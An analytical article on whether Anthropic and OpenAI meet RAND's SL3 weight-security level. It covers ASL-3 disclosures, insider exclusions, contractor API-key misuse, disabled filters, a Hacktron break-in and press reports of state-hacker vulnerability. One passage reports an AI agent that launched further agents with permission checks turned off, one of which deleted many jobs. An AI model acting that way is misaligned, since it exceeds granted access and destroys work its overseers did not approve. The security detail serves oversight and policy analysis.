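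The evidence that Anthropic met the standard came from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls and several security certificates. It also mentions that outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design, but it does not reproduce their findings. Anthropic was not claiming to have reached RAND's SL3, but a comparison with RAND's list shows how much an outsider could learn from the announcement:

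| Subject | RAND's SL3 list | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | 5.2% of employees, including "security-adjacent" roles |
| People who may copy the weights | Up to 20 | A second person must approve each request for access; no number given |
| Outgoing data | Restricted interfaces, one with an example limit of 1% of the weights' size a year | "Preliminary" limits on bandwidth; no rate given |
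| Independent layers of defence | Two, each able to hold alone | Many controls, with no claim that any would hold alone |
| Attempts to break in | An elite outside team with the system's code and an employee's login | Regular tests by outside specialists; no results given |

Only the staffing figures are directly comparable. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2 per cent is 52, two more than RAND's minimum of 50. If three of the 52 had "adjacent" jobs that RAND would not count, the company would fall below the minimum.

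The bandwidth limits were the most unusual of the new controls, and Anthropic called them experimental. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, so they were not yet that low when ASL-3 took effect, although other controls may have compensated. Anthropic was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and wrote that it was not declaring "total assurance".

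Anthropic had narrowed the standard shortly before announcing that it complied. Until 14 May, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. That day, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic distinguishes sophisticated insiders from basic ones by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking is therefore a sophisticated insider if they can request access to those systems.

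After the amendment, the standard therefore no longer covered the employees who could steal the weights most easily. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access applies mainly to these employees, but the company no longer promised that its controls would stop them. The new wording was easier to meet, but an outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have failed under the old wording.

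### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

A critic later argued on an internet forum that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment even after the amendment. The attackers that ASL-3 does cover include corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run on cloud platforms owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google develops competing models. Some data centre managers and executives at such companies may be able to reach the machines that process the weights. Using that access to copy a model would be corporate espionage, and the critic doubted that Anthropic could stop it.

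One possible answer is that these people are sophisticated insiders, because they have access to systems that process the weights, and that ASL-3 therefore excludes them. The critic objected that few readers of the policy would guess that "insider" could mean an executive at another company. On this reading, the exclusion might cover hundreds of people outside Anthropic with an opportunity and a motive to take the weights, though the critic acknowledged that the number might be only in the tens.

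An Anthropic employee rejected that reading and thought ASL-3 does cover people at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls and said that others at the company were responsible for that judgement. The employee also doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. The critic replied that almost nobody there did, but that what mattered was how many people could reach the machines.

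The footnote refers to access to systems and does not mention authorisation, which fits the critic's reading slightly better. The phrase "can request" gives some support to the employee's reading, since a technician who misuses a key to the server room doesn't request anything.

What Anthropic has to prove depends on which reading is right. It can meet a standard that excludes a partner's technician even if that technician could steal the weights. If the standard covers the technician, Anthropic has to be able to stop the theft, which depends on locks, encryption and alarms in someone else's building. Anthropic wrote that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access, but did not say who had checked that they did. The critic thought it unlikely that Anthropic was protected against such a theft, but had no access to test this suspicion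 and admitted to not knowing how to pursue the matter.

### What Anthropic conceded in its 2026 risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models. An appendix to the first, *Risk Report* (2026), describes a weight security programme that protects against most non-state attackers. The programme does not cover targeted state operations, sophisticated insiders, or about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's.

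Anthropic's stated reason for leaving out the strongest attackers changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, it excluded targeted state operations and the ten or so best-resourced groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not much increase their ability to do harm. In 2026, it wrote that defending against states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true of the same model, since a developer can lack protection that the model doesn't need, but only the 2026 reason is evidence of how secure the weights are.

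It is also the best public evidence about where Anthropic stood on RAND's scale. Unlike ASL-3, SL3's goal covers theft by employees with access to the weights, unless they work for a state. Anthropic was describing ASL-3 rather than SL3, and it may have been thinking mainly of states when it wrote that sentence, but it made no exception for insiders. If the sentence is taken literally, Anthropic had not reached SL3's goal in February 2026, regardless of how many of RAND's listed measures it had carried out. An outsider can give this admission more weight than a claim of success, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

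The appendix lists ten controls. For example, staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, only approved software runs on employees' devices, and technical rules stop anyone from saving the weights to storage outside Anthropic's control. None of the descriptions includes a data rate or a number of people.

Anthropic published its second report, also called *Risk Report* (2026), in August. A security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds the same ten controls and much the same exclusions as in the first. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six. In February it had marked only one redaction in the list, in the item on approval by a second person. Readers now know that most of the controls are qualified in some way, but can't tell whether the qualifications are trivial.

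In August, Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the attackers it excludes. Anthropic can judge its own security better than that of Google or OpenAI, whose internal systems it cannot inspect. The claim is plausible because RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, but RAND did not say that nobody could reach SL4 or stop insiders who act alone.

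Anthropic expected protecting its weights to get harder, because it is adding computers at providers whose security varies and its models are improving faster than its defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company closes easier ways to exploit its models, for instance by checking customers more carefully and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers. This is a problem for any fixed security level, because a company that improves its other safeguards can attract stronger attackers without changing how it stores its weights.

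An incident in the August report gives reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice every unauthorised action on its most sensitive machines. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, and copying a file does less visible damage than deleting one. The company believes that the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic's security team has separate systems for detecting intruders.

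### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

The August report also covers an incident in which outsiders used some of Anthropic's most capable models without permission. Anthropic hires other companies to supply people who rate its models' answers. A few of these raters exploited a flaw in their work platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They could then use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

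The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, while *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a period of about two weeks for Mythos Preview. Both can be right if the contractors had access to other models first. Anthropic learned of the problem in April from an outside tip rather than its own alarms, and closed the route the same day.

The contractors did not get the weights, so they could no longer use the models once Anthropic cut them off. Because SL3 concerns only the weights, the incident is not evidence that Anthropic fell short of it. It is better evidence about supplier security and detection, since RAND's SL3 list requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to meet the company's own security standard, and a supplier's staff had access for weeks that nobody at Anthropic noticed.

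News outlets had already reported unauthorised use of Mythos in April. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, as saying the intruders needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". This may have been the same incident, but a guessed web address differs from a flaw that exposes a key, so it is safer to treat the two accounts separately.

A second failure on the contractors' platforms is more troubling for anyone who relies on a company's own assessment. From May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, the filters that should block dangerous biology questions were off for all this traffic. Around 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations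 it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

These filters are part of ASL-3's protections against misuse, not theft. But Anthropic published its February risk report while they were off, and later conceded that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its estimate of the relevant risk as of February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the episode shows that a developer can sincerely but wrongly claim to meet its own standard for eleven months because it did not think to check one of the places where the standard applied.

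### Three people break into OpenAI

The best-known test of OpenAI's defences in 2026 came from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Its researchers broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) explains that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

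An SL3 company should withstand ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months. Three researchers are a much smaller team, but the comparison is complicated because an AI model did some of the work and RAND's definition counts only people. A headline about a break-in is also not enough to tell whether OpenAI was at SL3. It was not if the three could have gone on to take the weights. It may have been if a second, independent layer of defence would have stopped them, since RAND expects the first layer to fail sometimes.

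### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were "at or just below" SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

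Two former officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought this was well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, complained that the companies' spending on security did not match what they said about the risks. She thought they could do much more and should be required to. In the remarks that Faisal reports, she did not discuss which level they had reached.

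Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. Faisal mentions no response from RAND.

Anthropic's objection is serious. A reviewer without inside access can read a company's publications, interview current and former staff, and look for weaknesses in internet-facing systems, but can't see the list of people who may copy the weights, confirm that two layers of defence are independent, or find out whether a red team reached the model. Such a reviewer's finding that a company had fully reached SL3 would be very weak evidence.

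Showing that a company falls short of a level takes less evidence than showing that it meets one, because one serious gap is enough. Anthropic disclosed such a gap itself, saying in February and again in August that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders. RAND would not have needed access to Anthropic's systems to conclude that the company was just below SL3's goal. The objection is stronger against more precise claims, such as a count of the SL3 measures Anthropic lacks.

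The case against OpenAI depends more on the unnamed sources. OpenAI's safety framework lists practices without naming the attackers they should stop, so it contains no comparable admission. Anthropic's objection also concerns its own assessment and doesn't show how much RAND saw at OpenAI.

News sites changed the finding as they repeated it. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that both companies are "below the required Rand Corporation Level 3 standard". The original sources did not rule out that either company had reached SL3, and RAND does not require anyone to reach it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) keeps "at or just below" but calls RAND's levels "widely accepted standards", although RAND expressly declined to give them that status.

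"Just below" is unclear because RAND's report has no such grade. It could mean that a company has nearly all of the 40 new SL3 measures, that it would stop criminal gangs but not insiders, or that a reviewer was unsure. A company missing only a few measures might reach SL3 within months, while one that couldn't stop insiders might have to change how its researchers work. A rating from before Anthropic's security push in April could also have been out of date by December.

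### Estimates for the industry as a whole

Outsiders' estimates for other developers mostly cover frontier companies as a group. An early one came before most people had heard of RAND's levels. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and formed a very poor opinion of the companies' defences against spies. Insiders know things that their companies don't publish, but those who agree to meet outside researchers may be the most worried.

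*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, reaches a similar conclusion about states. The speaker thought companies were "not yet there" but that the problem was solvable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on Substack, does use RAND's scale and judges frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That sounds more generous than Rosen's "not even fully", but the difference may be small, because a company could be broadly strong enough against the attackers at SL3 and still fall short on part of that level's goal.

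A single rating for the industry also hides differences between companies. Google's safety framework recommends levels, which is different from claiming to have reached them. The texts METR quoted from Meta and xAI in December 2025 did not use RAND's levels. Outsiders therefore have no clear claim in those documents to test, and a company that makes no claim avoids the kind of argument Anthropic has had to answer.

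The companies seem to be preparing for stronger attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. RAND's SL4 list calls for at least ten people with experience of state-level attacks, so such recruits would help a company move towards SL4, but hiring them does not show how far the company has got.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

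Some of these disputes would end if an assessor could look at the right servers. Others would continue even if everyone had complete access, because people disagree about what the level or standard requires.

| Question | About facts or meaning? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could a cloud partner's technician copy Anthropic's weights? | Facts | A test at the partner's data centre |
| Is that technician a "sophisticated insider"? | Meaning | A clearer definition from Anthropic |
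| Did Anthropic meet ASL-3 in May 2025? | Both | The definition first, then evidence from that time |
| Could Hacktron have gone on to reach OpenAI's weights? | Facts | A technical account of what lay beyond the first break-in |
| Can a company be at SL3 if it would stop gangs but not employees with access? | Meaning | The text of RAND's goal, which implies that it can't |
| How many of RAND's SL3 measures does each company lack? | Mostly facts | An inspection, with rules for substitutes |
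| What does "just below SL3" mean? | Meaning | An explanation from whoever gave the rating |

The forum critic and the Anthropic employee would have had to agree on which people Anthropic had to stop before inspecting a data centre could settle their dispute. Similarly, if RAND counted employees with access among those people and Anthropic did not, they could examine the same evidence and report different results.

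The sources largely agree on the finding that matters most for national security, which is that leading developers are not yet secure against foreign states. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop states that use new zero-day attacks. Rosen, the unnamed sources and the Substack essay all put the leading companies at SL3 or lower, and SL3 does not cover a state's targeted operations. Whether Anthropic is at SL3 or just below it matters much more for defending against criminal gangs and dishonest employees than against foreign intelligence agencies.
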